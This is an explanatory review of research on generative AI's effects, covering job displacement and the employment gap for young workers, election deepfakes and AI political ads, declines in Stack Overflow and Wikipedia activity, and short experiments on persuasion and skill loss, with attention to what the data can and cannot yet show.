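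Ordinary difference-in-differences on the same data showed unemployment rising by 1.2 percentage points in exposed occupations. Chen and colleagues rightly rejected that estimate because unemployment in the two groups had followed different paths long before ChatGPT. A researcher who had used only the simpler method would have reported a harm.

The rise in earnings is also doubtful because the survey changed its cap on the highest pay in April 2024, from a fixed $2,884 a week to the average pay of the top 3 percent of earners. Recorded earnings in exposed occupations rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. If one worker in ten in an exposed occupation earned more than the old cap and was now recorded at $4,000 a week, the occupation's average would rise by about $112 a week, or roughly $77 in 2010 prices, even if no one got a raise.

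In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations. Workers reported that AI saved them 2.8 percent of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours. In a March 2026 follow-up, they compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI with workplaces that did not. According to Meng and Chen, the follow-up found that early-career employment had fallen, but no more steeply where employers encouraged AI. Comparing workplaces comes closer to testing whether AI caused the fall than comparing occupations does, because it is based on what employers did with AI rather than on what AI might do to a job.

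Anthropic's March 2026 study of unemployment, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no clear deterioration among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI. Meng and Chen estimate that the smallest gap this method could detect is about 1 percentage point. In their own version of the comparison, covering November 2022 to January 2026, they found a rise of 0.21 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.58.

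Unemployment is a weak measure of displacement, because many people who lose a job find another or stop looking. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of displaced workers become unemployed and that 45 percent of the unemployed find work or stop looking each month. On those assumptions, employers would have to cut about 1.8 percent of a group's jobs every month to keep its unemployment rate 1 point higher. Over three years, those cuts would total well over half of the group's original jobs.

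### Workers' fears and the measured effects

Workers expect far more job losses than economists have found. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent. Those who used AI at work put it at 25 percent on average, and the figure rose with hours of use. In a 2024 survey by the New York Federal Reserve, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 percent.

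Hartley and colleagues then checked whether exposed occupations had suffered. They predicted each occupation's adoption from how many of its tasks AI can speed up, rather than using actual adoption, because firms in trouble may push their staff to use AI. Each ten points of predicted adoption went with 2.7 percent fewer job postings and a rise of 0.14 percentage points in the share of workers moving from a job into unemployment each month, which is normally about 1.1 percent. Neither estimate was statistically significant. The confidence intervals rule out a fall in postings of more than about 8 percent and a rise in the monthly rate of more than about 0.37 points.

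They concluded that the fears "are not borne out", but the interval for job loss is wider than it looks because monthly losses add up. An extra 0.37 percentage points of job loss a month would add up to 8.5 percent of workers over two years. In an occupation with predicted adoption 20 points higher than elsewhere, the extra loss could be 16 percent, not far from the 20 percent that workers fear.

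The verdict was also premature. The survey did not include a question about job loss until 2025, so none of the two-year forecast periods will end before 2027. Workers who did not use AI were first asked in March 2026, so their two years end in March 2028. But the postings data stop in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that workers may be correctly forecasting losses that have not yet happened.

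In one check, Hartley and colleagues replaced the task-based exposure score with one that Anthropic built from records of actual use. Postings then fell by 11 percent for every ten points of adoption, which was significant at the 1 percent level. They discount this result because firms that are already cutting costs may use AI most. That is a reasonable worry, but a score based on what AI could do misses where employers actually use it. With these data, economists find either no effect on vacancies or a large one, depending on which score they use.

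### How much job loss the studies leave possible

Meng and Chen, two researchers at New York University, asked how much displacement the missing decline excludes. They took as their benchmark the case in which employers turn all the time that AI saves into lost jobs, which they call full conversion. In simplified form, the calculation has five steps:

1. US workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their work hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. An hour spent with AI therefore saves about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes.
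2. Under full conversion, each unit of AI time cuts employment by 0.36 units. An occupation that does 10 percent of its work with AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs.
3. Meng and Chen assume that an occupation's AI time is proportional to its exposure score. The exposed occupations in the Budget Lab's comparison would then do about 12.8 percentage points more of their work with AI than the comparison group.
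4. They re-estimated that comparison with CPS data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment grew 1.3 percent more in the exposed group, with an interval from −5.0 to +7.6 percent.
5. Dividing the worst case, a 5.0 percent relative fall, by 12.8 points of AI time gives a loss of 0.39 per unit of AI time.

The upper bound of 0.39 is higher than the benchmark of 0.36, so the data do not rule out full conversion. Full conversion would have produced a relative fall of about 4.6 percent. The interval includes that fall, no effect, and a gain of 7 percent. Meng and Chen got the same result from two other comparisons, one following a design that Chandar used in an earlier paper and the other using a government survey of employers.

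| Comparison | Window | Upper bound on job loss per unit of AI time | Full-conversion benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, CPS | early 2022 to early 2026 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar's design, CPS | late 2022 to early 2025 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Employer survey, 686 occupations | May 2022 to May 2025 | 0.54–0.63 | 0.35 |

Even if employers turned all the hours workers save into job cuts, the loss would be modest for the economy as a whole. Workers said in mid-2026 that they were saving 2.2 percent of hours, which would mean losing about one job in 45. If Meng and Chen's assumptions hold, the studies do rule out much larger losses, such as a tenth of the jobs in exposed occupations. But losing one job in 45 could be severe if the losses fell on a single group. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the payroll sample in November 2022, so if they bore all the losses, nearly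 a third of their jobs would go.

#### How much precision would have to improve

In the employer survey, the standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent to exclude full conversion if the estimate stayed the same. Standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this would take between four and eight times as much independent data.

The CPS comparison is closer to the benchmark, but it is still too imprecise to reliably detect a 4.6 percent fall. Its standard error is about 3.2 points and would have to be about 1.6 for a fall of that size to be the minimum detectable effect. To halve the standard error, the government would need to interview about four times as many households, which is unlikely.

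More use of AI would also make an effect easier to detect. If AI time doubled, full conversion would mean a relative fall of about 9.2 percent, which the current standard error is small enough to detect. AI's share of work hours rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year between late 2024 and mid-2026. At that pace it would reach twice its early-2026 level around 2030, but that date could easily be too early or too late. Hartley and colleagues found that the share of workers using AI levelled off in late 2025, but AI agents that work alone could displace people without adding to the hours workers report spending with AI. The standard error may also grow as the comparison stretches further from 2022.

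#### The assumptions

The assumption that AI time is proportional to exposure matters most, and the little evidence available goes against it. Across 22 broad occupational groups, Meng and Chen found that AI hours rose with exposure only 0.23 times as steeply as proportionality implies. If this held for individual occupations, exposed workers would do only about 3 points more of their work with AI than the comparison group. Full conversion would then produce a relative fall of about 1 percent, which the CPS could not detect. Excluding full conversion would require hours to rise at least 1.10 times as steeply as proportionality implies. Meng and Chen warn that averages for broad groups cannot show how AI time varies between individual occupations.

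They also assume that every occupation responds the same way to an hour of AI use and that nobody moves from exposed to less exposed jobs, since such moves would exaggerate the loss. To allow for differences that existed before AI, Meng and Chen also removed the trend from 2015 to 2019, but the bound fell only to 0.38. An earlier run of that version with 499 simulation draws had excluded full conversion, but a run with about two million did not. They acknowledge that they made many of these choices after seeing the results.

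Danish data give a tighter limit. Humlum and Vestergaard's results allow early-career workers' share of jobs to have fallen by at most 0.33 percentage points more in workplaces that encouraged AI use than in others. If the number of older workers stayed the same, that is a loss of about 0.36 percent of all jobs in those workplaces. Staff there were about 35 percentage points more likely to use AI, and users saved about 3 percent of their time, so AI saved roughly an extra 1 percent of working time. By Meng and Chen's calculation, at most about a third of the saved time turned into lost jobs for young workers. This is the best evidence so far that not all the time AI saves turns into lost jobs, though it covers one small country and assumes that people who used AI because their employers encouraged it saved as much time as the average user.

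### The gap for young workers

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment at these ages fell by only 1.9 percent.

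By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. In earlier versions of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen led with gaps of 13 and 16 percent, which they had adjusted for events that affected each firm as a whole. Reading the series as a rise from 13 to 19 percent therefore mixes two measures.

Employers opened the gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in other occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation of automated use, in which people hand a whole task to Claude. Collaborative use had no such association.

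The gap was still widening in the October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, though less clearly for women. Over the previous year, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed fifth. Employment of men the same age fell by 3.1 percent in the most exposed fifth and grew by 1.1 percent in the least exposed.

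Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, describe their results as patterns, not causal estimates, and do not regard any single study as definitive. Their payroll data come from ADP, whose client firms may differ from other employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government household survey, where the interval included zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial firms, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. In education, health and public administration, the payroll data show a gap of 7.4 points, while in the government survey the most exposed jobs grew faster, by 24.5 points. Changes in the Census Bureau's survey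 weighting explain part of the disagreement.

The estimates that compare workers within the same firm have also weakened. In August 2025, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth was about 12 percent and statistically significant. After the three economists improved how they match jobs to occupations and extended the data, the same sample rules gave a decline of about 5 percent, which was not significant. The decline in the second most exposed fifth stayed at 10 to 12 percent and remained significant. An effect of AI should usually be stronger where exposure is higher, so this pattern counts somewhat against AI as the cause.

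### Rival explanations

Similar gaps opened long before generative AI existed. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, government figures from employers' records. It compares the change in employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries with the change in other industries, then subtracts the same comparison for people aged 35 to 44. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen about 16 percent behind by the end of 2025. Using the same AI exposure scores, Meng and Chen found a gap of about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–2009 recession.

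A gap of this size can therefore open without AI. The recent gap is still unusual, for two reasons. In the earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas their employment has recently risen by about 2 percent, although that estimate is imprecise. The earlier gaps also followed recessions, and the United States was not in recession between 2023 and 2025. In most three-year periods without a recession, the same measure lay between −8 and +9 percent. Either AI or another new factor contributed to the recent gap, or white-collar employers cut hiring as they would in a recession while the rest of the economy kept growing.

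Events in particular sectors could also have caused the gap. When Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure scores at random among industries within the same broad sector, 12 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

Household survey data from the CPS provide only weak evidence of the gap. Meng and Chen estimate that young workers in exposed occupations were 2 percent behind between November 2022 and June 2025, and 12 percent behind between July 2025 and September 2026. The survey could not reliably have detected a gap smaller than about 11 percent in the earlier period, so using it to conclude in mid-2025 that there was no effect would have been premature. The later estimate falls to 2 percent, and is no longer significant, when each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

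#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet, whose study Brookings summarises, found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall faster than in other occupations that year, before ChatGPT's release. They think higher interest rates explain the timing better than ChatGPT does. Frank and colleagues also found that exposed jobs had deteriorated before ChatGPT.

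Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates do not explain why hiring fell so much more for entry-level workers. In the payroll data for workers aged 22 to 25, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 points behind the least exposed, and 17.8 points behind after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

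The adjustment is weaker than the near-identical numbers suggest. It relies on how employment reacted to interest-rate changes before 2020, when goods-producing industries reacted most, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software or consulting firms. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries had fallen 12.4 percent behind by mid-2025, and attributed up to a quarter of that gap to monetary policy.

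Both sides may be partly right. With the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. If that is correct, AI's effect on these workers began in 2024, and economists have about two and a half years of data on it instead of four.

#### The pandemic, education and remote work

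The pandemic also distorted the comparison. Exposed occupations, many of which people could do from home, gained about 13 points relative to other occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after November 2022 and are harder to explain as a correction.

Of the rival explanations, education reduces the gap most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 17.9 to 9.1 points and is barely significant. In another sample of firms, it falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points and is not significant. Students whose courses were disrupted in 2020 and 2021 may be less prepared for office work, so employers may have hired fewer of them. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach,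 in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data contain few cases that could separate the two explanations. The gap also appears in jobs that do not need a degree, which disrupted university courses cannot explain.

Remote work may have made employers less willing to hire beginners, who learn a great deal from colleagues sitting nearby. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that AI exposure predicted much less of the fall in junior hiring once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on payroll data and found that AI exposure predicted a larger fall after the adjustment, while remote work predicted almost none. The first study defines junior hires by seniority and the second by age, and nobody has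 yet shown which dataset is more reliable.

### Whether claims of harm are premature

In a Brookings article, Jed Kolko concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups of workers are premature. He points out that exposure scores conflict with one another, and that exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, such as how much employers over-hired for them during the pandemic. He also distrusts companies' own accounts, because a chief executive would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit to hiring too many people.

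He is right about the cause of the young workers' gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who first reported it, agree with him. But the gap is well established. It appears in payroll records and in the government's employer records, and it has widened since their first report. Young people are having a hard time whatever the reason. The Stanford research institute SIEPR put the unemployment rate of new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, and considers AI a possible contributor.

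Kolko also argues that AI is so new that any lasting effect would take years to appear in employment data. If so, the lack of an overall decline by 2026 is as weak a signal as the young workers' gap. A sceptic who dismisses the gap for this reason cannot cite the lack of a decline as proof that workers have nothing to fear.

### Which claims economists can judge now

Some disputes, such as the one over pay, need only a better analysis of existing data. Chen and colleagues' comparison could be repeated today with median earnings, which a cap on the highest earnings does not change.

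Finding the cause of the young workers' gap will take longer. Economists would need to know which employers had adopted AI by a given date, then compare their later hiring of young people with that of similar firms that had not. ADP removes its clients' names, so researchers cannot match its payroll records to data on AI use. The government's employer records could support such a study, but they come out about nine months late. If researchers recorded adoption at the end of 2026, then by about autumn 2028 they could see its effect on hiring in 2027.

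| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 | What would settle it | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has already caused mass job losses across the economy | False, on data to mid-2026 | Existing payroll and survey data | Now |
| AI has displaced almost nobody in exposed occupations | Too early | AI hours for each occupation, with either half the present standard error or twice the AI use | About 2030 at the recent pace of growth |
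| Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind their peers | True, though the size is in dispute | Existing payroll and employer records | Now |
| AI caused most of that gap | Too early | Employers' AI adoption, matched to their later hiring | Autumn 2028 |
| A fifth of workers will lose their jobs to AI within two years | Too early | A second interview with the workers surveyed in March 2026 | March 2028 |
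| AI has raised pay in exposed occupations | Unproven | Median earnings, or pay records without a cap | Now, with a new analysis |

The period for Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs ends in May 2030. The employment gap for young workers widened by about 4 points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. Even if AI caused the entire gap, losses would have to speed up for the forecast to come true.

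## Studies of AI's effect on shared knowledge

Unlike Amodei's forecast, the best-known forecast about AI and shared knowledge (the facts and sources that people rely on in common) covered a period that has already ended, in January 2026. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and tied the ranking to the spread of generative AI.

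The ranking came from a survey in which, according to the sustainable-development institute IISD, 1,490 experts judged the severity of global risks over one, two and ten years. Misinformation ranked first over two years, ahead of extreme weather and polarisation, and fifth over ten. The ranking shows only how the experts rated misinformation relative to other risks, so misinformation might have lost first place without becoming any less harmful, for example if floods had killed a million people in 2025.

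The forum also wrote that misinformation would present "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process", but did not say how to measure that challenge. Computer Weekly's *Davos 2025* (2025) reports that a year later the forum again ranked misinformation as the top risk for the next two years. This moved the deadline to January 2027, just as repeating Amodei's five-year prediction moves its deadline.

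The forecast covered two harms. Fakes might interfere with the 2024 elections, in which almost three billion people were due to vote, and sophisticated ones might more slowly damage what the forum called "trust in information and institutions". Most early verdicts on the forecast were about the elections.

### Counting deepfakes after the 2024 elections

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not bring a wave of political misinformation. They checked this prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, by reviewing every case of AI use in the 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 cases were financial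 scams.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using a video editor or a voice actor. The News Literacy Project found ordinary editing tricks, which Kapoor and Narayanan call cheap fakes, seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the US election. People mostly accept false stories that suit the views they already hold, so extra fakes compete for the same audience and persuade few others.

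The cost argument is convincing for a single fake. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the best-known one, a phone message in President Biden's cloned voice, in 20 minutes for $1. Saving a few hundred dollars on it hardly mattered. But someone who wanted 10,000 different messages for 10,000 small audiences would spend $3 million making them by hand, if each cost $300, and $10,000 with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that distribution is the bottleneck, and the 2024 cases fit that. But a chatbot that millions of people already consult is itself a means of distribution, and we can learn little about the effect of its answers by counting fake pictures and recordings.

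They also doubt that better technology will change this, and point to false alarms over OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Those alarms count mainly against people who thought a flood of lies was probable each time, rather than merely possible.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, monitored the elections as they happened. King's College London reports that an early study found examples of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. According to IET (2024), the institute's researchers confirmed only 16 viral cases during the British general election campaign, and another 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. They found far more in the United States, though Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, quotes them calling even that volume "relatively moderate".

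Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI misinformation had meaningfully affected any election result that year. There was little of it compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often already agreed with it.

#### What a count can test

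"No conclusive evidence" would mean more if researchers had been able to detect an effect of a plausible size. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people before a deepfake goes viral and another 1,000 afterwards. The standard error of the change in a candidate's support is about 2.2 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 6 points. A deepfake that moved one voter in a hundred could decide a close election, but the change would be too small for those polls to detect. CREST's *Disinformation*, a review of the year's influence operations, found little direct evidence of effects but described small, short-lived ones as possible on less prominent issues. The counts and the polls therefore rule out very large effects from fakes, but not small ones.

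Counts of deepfakes are even less informative about trust. Stockwell describes a British candidate whom people falsely accused of not existing because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He received online abuse, but a tally of deepfake attacks would not include him, since nobody had made a deepfake of him. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly set aside a related problem, the liar's dividend, in which a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI-made. Both harms can grow while the number of fakes stays small, because they depend on people knowing that fakes exist.

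The tallies are also incomplete. *Generative Propaganda (2025)* found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations, so a search for deception misses most of what they do. New York University researchers who built an archive of AI election content received very few submissions from political consultants, and they write in a Brookings article that researchers have lost access to large-scale data on what people see on social media. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the WIRED list may have many gaps, though a separate German Marshall Fund list had only 133 entries.

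To judge whether trust is falling, pollsters have to ask comparable people the same question year after year. If the share of people who trust what they see in the news fell by 1 percentage point a year, pollsters who compared their first and latest surveys of 1,000 people would need about six years to detect the fall reliably. With 10,000 people in each survey, they would need about two. These surveys would not show how much of the fall was due to AI, because trust in the news media was already falling in many countries before ChatGPT.

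Some people concluded too early that the harm had already happened. In December, NPR (2024) quoted the view that there had been "a general polluting of the information ecosystem where people just started to give up". That may be true, but an impression formed at the end of one election year has no baseline. It was too early to say whether AI had slowly eroded trust. The narrower prediction that AI fakes would visibly overturn elections in 2024 failed.

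The 2024 verdicts were about that year's AI tools, which have since improved. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security centre, looked at elections in 2025 and found people using AI for scams, attempts to lower turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that is harder to debunk.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI in paid advertising far more in 2026 than in 2024, when they hardly used it. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by May, with about $20 million behind them. By 4 September it had found 164, with just under $80 million behind them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that the total had reached 220 ads and $137 million by 11 October, and that more than 70 percent of the ads did not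 disclose that they used AI. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported the journalism institute Poynter's figure of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount.

AI advertising did rise, but the multiple depends on a very small starting figure. The project detected under $50,000 of it in 2024. If the project missed most of the ads because nobody was looking hard yet, and the true amount was $500,000, then $187 million is 374 times as much, not 3,000 times. The project finds ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own coders, and describes its totals as an undercount.

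Less than four weeks after the election, Javaid (2026) gave a verdict on the ads' effect in the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Javaid reported that, after heavy losses, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Republican-affiliated groups had made about 90 percent of the AI ads. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won a Senate seat in Texas.

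Election results like these cannot show by themselves how the ads affected the vote. Republicans could have lost as they did whether the ads cost them votes, had no effect, or prevented worse losses. Campaigns could distinguish these possibilities by showing an AI ad in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes there with those elsewhere.

Existing studies measure people's reactions to AI media rather than how they vote. Consumers in a study described by Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, preferred ads made by people. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports growing evidence that AI campaign ads may backfire. However, a Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes can sway opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. These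 findings are compatible, because viewers may dislike an ad that looks artificial and still believe a clip that does not.

Rogelberg quotes Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, who worries about voters being tempted to decide "I'm not going to believe anything". An ad could push people in that direction without winning any votes, so election results would not reveal this effect.

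### Speech, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Researchers can say more about causes when they can compare against something similar that the change did not affect. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, which first appeared in 2024, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin studied whether people had begun to talk like ChatGPT. They identified words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and built synthetic controls for them from other words whose use in speech had followed the same trend before November 2022.

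The study's first version covered about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some words typical of ChatGPT up to about 50 percent more often than before. A later version added several hundred thousand podcast episodes, and the increase appeared in both the talks and the podcasts. The podcasts matter because a lecturer may be reading a script that ChatGPT drafted, while people in a conversation mostly are not.

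Most national comparisons lack an unexposed control group because nearly every speaker has now encountered a chatbot. This design avoids the problem by using words that ChatGPT does not favour as the control. However, when a speaker says "delve" instead of "explore", one word gains at the other's expense, so a control containing "explore" would exaggerate the gap. Eighteen months is also a short time in which to judge a change in language. A study of research abstracts found that "delve" became less common after people started mocking it as a sign of AI in early 2024. A change in vocabulary also does not prove that people think more alike.

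The evidence on public question-and-answer sites concerns knowledge more directly. Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, and the answers stayed online for everyone else. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, a 2024 paper by R. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, compares posts on Stack Overflow with posts on its Russian and Chinese counterparts, where access to ChatGPT was restricted, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful.

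Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25 percent relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites and mathematics forums. The researchers call this a lower bound, since some users of those sites were also using ChatGPT. The fall was larger for the most widely used programming languages. It was about as large among experienced users as among beginners, and user ratings of post quality did not change, which suggests that the site lost more than repetitive questions.

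A quarter fewer posts is a loss to the public archive, but it need not mean that programmers know less, since they may get better answers in private. Any harm would come later, when a new programming tool appears and nobody has publicly explained how to fix its faults. Six months of data is too little to test for that. Another study, by Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen, found no similar decline in programming communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

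Nobody could repeat the comparison today, because the same forums would no longer be an unaffected baseline. Russian and Chinese programmers now have capable chatbots, and chatbots have become good at mathematics.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, published in 2025 by Liang Lyu and colleagues, used difference-in-differences to compare Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output on the same subject with articles that resembled it less. Among newly created, popular articles, editing and reading both fell more for the similar ones. The comparison measures this relative decline but not the total loss, because a reader who stops visiting Wikipedia altogether lowers the figures for both groups.

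The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year. It had just improved its bot detection and reclassified some earlier traffic that had seemed human. The measured fall therefore depends partly on how well the foundation can tell people from bots, which gets harder as bot traffic grows.

News sites face a similar loss of visitors. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search page included an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent without one. People often asked different kinds of question in the searches that produced summaries, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. A month of clicks is also not enough to tell how many newsrooms will close or which stories will go unreported as a result.

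Experiments can test whether AI makes people's writing more alike. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own culture, some of them with AI suggestions. They found that the suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards American styles within a single session (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2025). It would take months to find out whether people keep that style when they write alone, or resent it and switch the suggestions off.

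### Short experiments on persuasion and skill

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, was one of two large studies in December 2025 that tested whether chatbots can change political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. A conversation persuaded people roughly 40 to 50 percent more than a written message from the same kind of model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

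Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on voters who talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. In the United States, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for political television ads, and random assignment shows that the chatbots caused them.

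Researchers measured these changes in opinion among people who had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, and in most of the main tests they asked for participants' opinions straight afterwards. Outside a study, voters can close the window or hear the other side from another chatbot an hour later. When researchers in the *Science* study surveyed some participants again after a month, roughly two fifths of the original effect remained.

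Nobody can work out the effect of years of use from that figure. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone 10 points, and 4 points remain a month later. If the remainder keeps shrinking at the same rate, twelve conversations leave the person about 17 points from where they started. If the 4 points left from each conversation are permanent, the total is 54. The one-month data fit both calculations, and neither allows for people growing bored or suspicious.

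The experiments on skill were also short, though their immediate results are worrying. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom used an AI assistant to practise mathematics in only four 90-minute sessions. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

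Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in January 2026. They asked 52 people to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 percent, and the others averaged 67 percent. With so few people, the size of the gap is uncertain. The quiz tested what they had learned that day, so it didn't measure whether experienced programmers forget what they already know.

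The best evidence on forgetting comes from doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before they had the tool, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it.

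The study was not a randomised experiment, however, so the patients whom doctors examined without AI after its arrival may have differed from earlier ones, and the doctors may have been busier. The study also does not show whether the skill would keep declining for years, level off, or return after a week's practice. Patients may still be better off overall if the tool is always available and works well, since the loss of skill matters most when the tool fails.

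### What to measure each year, and from when

People who want to judge these predictions better in 2030 need to choose the measures now. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that held a workshop on measuring changes due to generative AI, suggests asking which other factors influence the system and how to account for them. For shared knowledge, how to account for them depends on whether anything remains that AI has not affected.

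| Possible harm | What to measure every year | Baseline | Comparison group in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust | The same survey question, plus a test of telling real clips from fake ones | Surveys from before November 2022; the clip test has to start from its first year | No comparable country without AI |
| Fewer public answers | New questions and accepted answers on open forums | Site archives for 2015 to 2022 | The original one has gone |
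| Decline of Wikipedia | Active editors, and human page views with one fixed bot filter | Edits up to 2022; views from the latest filter | Subjects that chatbots handle badly, a shrinking group |
| Sameness of speech | Frequency of a fixed list of words | Recordings from before November 2022 | Other words, but almost no unexposed speakers |
| Political persuasion | Opinions of the same people, in groups with and without chatbot conversations | Their answers before the first conversation | Researchers can create one by lottery |
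| Loss of skill | Performance on the same task without AI | Exam and medical records from before adoption | Later adopters, for a few more years |

AI's effects on trust and on publicly posted answers are the hardest to judge. Early figures for both survive, so researchers can describe the change since 2022, but they can no longer observe a similar society or programming site without AI for comparison. The best remaining option is to compare people or places that use AI more with those that use it less. This comparison understates the harm if light users also suffer, for example because the forums they read have emptied.

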